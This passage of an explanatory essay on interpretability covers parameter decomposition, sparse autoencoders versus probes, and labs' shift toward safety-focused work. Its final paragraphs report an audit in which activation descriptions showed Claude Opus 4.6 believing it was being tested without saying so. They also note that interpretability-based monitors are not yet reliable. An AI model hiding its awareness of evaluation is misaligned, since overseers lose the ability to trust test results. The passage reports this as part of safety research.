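The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on each input. Every part was as large as the whole model, so the method took too much computation for anything but toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) made the parts much smaller, but researchers had applied it only to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small when the third version appeared. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this version, adversarial parameter decomposition, and used it on a complete four-layer language model.

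The method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + D$$

Each part $u_c v_c^\top$ projects the activation onto the direction $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. The remainder $D$ should be small. For every token, a second network estimates each part's importance $g_c$, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). Training then multiplies each part by a factor $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, runs the model with the changed weights, and penalises any change in its predictions. It also penalises large values of $g_c$, so that few parts count as needed.

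The decomposition must hold for any permitted choice of factors. Suppose one part raises the score of a token by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together could wrongly treat both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, so both must count as needed. Nobody can try every combination, so the stochastic method samples factors at random, and the adversarial method also searches for the factors that change the output most.

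This condition should resolve the circle example. If the weights were split into parts that each read one arc's direction, many parts would count as needed at once, because a point on one arc also projects strongly onto the neighbouring directions and removing some of those parts would change the output. Two parts that read $x$ and $y$ would be enough instead. In the simple $x^2$ example, the output weights are already a single part that reads $w$. The method should also separate colour from shape if the later weights read them separately, and keep "blue square" as one part if they read the combination.

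Circuits that share neurons are harder to separate. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy model that packs 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. The weights of eight circuits can add up to a single part of the permitted form, and if training penalizes only the number of parts needed, it does not favor splitting that part. They therefore added a penalty on parts that the model needs often. They are not confident that this is the best choice, and some parts in their language model still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of the projection.

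### How well the weight parts work

Bushnaq and colleagues split the language model's 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were still in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these parts per token.

With all parts switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Scaling each part by its estimated importance raised the loss to 2.99, which the original model had reached after only 9% of its training. SAEs do about as poorly by this measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

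The search for damaging factors is a harder test. Its measure is the divergence between the original predictions and the changed ones, which is zero if they are identical. After 20 steps of search, the divergence was 0.83, and the model's text still made some sense. After 160 steps it was 25. Uniform guessing would give at most 10.8, so changing parts that the method rates as unneeded can make the model far worse than chance in the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at that point, though they argue that complete robustness isn't the right goal.

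They also compared the method with transcoders on the same model. For a given number of active units, the method's parts raised the loss less than the latents of ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did. But the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations, while the parts had been trained to match the final output. With matched objectives, the parts no longer had a clear lead. The transcoders still did well mainly on the objective they had been trained on, while the parts held up better on others.

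The parts have practical advantages that do not depend on this comparison. They can also be found in attention layers, which have been difficult for SAEs and transcoders, and many of them span several attention heads. Researchers can also edit the parts, because they are pieces of the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the parts involved in predicting emotions by hand, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

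None of this proves that the parts are the model's own units. Bushnaq and colleagues call accurate reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, and they note that one must first accept that such units exist outside toy models. The method also depends on data, because researchers can judge whether a part is needed, and what it means, only from the inputs on which it matters. The language model has 67 million parameters, far fewer than the models on which researchers have trained SAEs.

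### Are the neurons good enough?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, doubts that any of this untangling is necessary. He revisited InceptionV1, an image-recognition network and the source of some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to flaws in the network's architecture and to weak tools, not to superposition. He reports that 99–100% of neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to model size or training data. He adds that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable too.

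He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study the neurons directly, and the model certainly computes with neurons. But the $x^2$ example applies to neurons as well. Each of its ten neurons has a simple description, such as "on when $x$ exceeds 0.3", but the next layer uses a combination of all ten. Researchers would still have to find such combinations, though legible neurons would make this easier.

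### Using SAEs without this claim

Heimersheim distinguishes two views of SAEs. In the first, they are a convenient tool for describing and changing activations that works well but isn't uniquely principled, so the latents need not match the model's own units. In the second, the latents show how the model itself understands the world. He wants more evidence for the second view.

Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons in which SAEs did not outperform other tools. In one, researchers used Gemma 2 9B to train classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning were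 better at making a model bring up a given concept.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. The team tested whether SAE latents help to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes generalised better, and the team gave SAEs lower priority.

These results don't settle what the latents represent. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept and an SAE doesn't, so the probe could do better even if every latent were one of the model's features. Peng and colleagues add that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it copies. They argue that the comparisons all start from a concept the researcher can already name, and that many methods work in that case. SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concepts matter. For example, a researcher who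 wants to know what makes people click on news headlines can train an SAE on headlines, pick out the latents that predict clicks, and read their descriptions, such as "protests or actions of dissent". A probe can't do this because it has to be trained on a concept chosen in advance.

The argument is convincing for headlines, because the finding is about the text. If headlines about protest get more clicks, that is true whether or not the language model has a protest feature. Peng and colleagues' other main success is tracing concepts inside language models as they add numbers or write poems. That finding is about the model, so it depends on the latents matching what the model uses. Discovering an unknown concept therefore doesn't avoid Apollo's problem if the question is how the model works.

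The two best-known industry teams have moved away from this question, at least in its most ambitious form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. A full account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult.

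Both teams still study the insides of models, and SAEs remain in use. In June 2026 Anthropic published work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation, and called SAEs "a valuable tool". But Lindsey's update puts more weight on methods that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

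A description in words can express a curve or a combination of concepts that a list of latents would break up. But these autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations from a single layer, so Apollo's argument applies to them too. A description can be accurate and still mention things the model never uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
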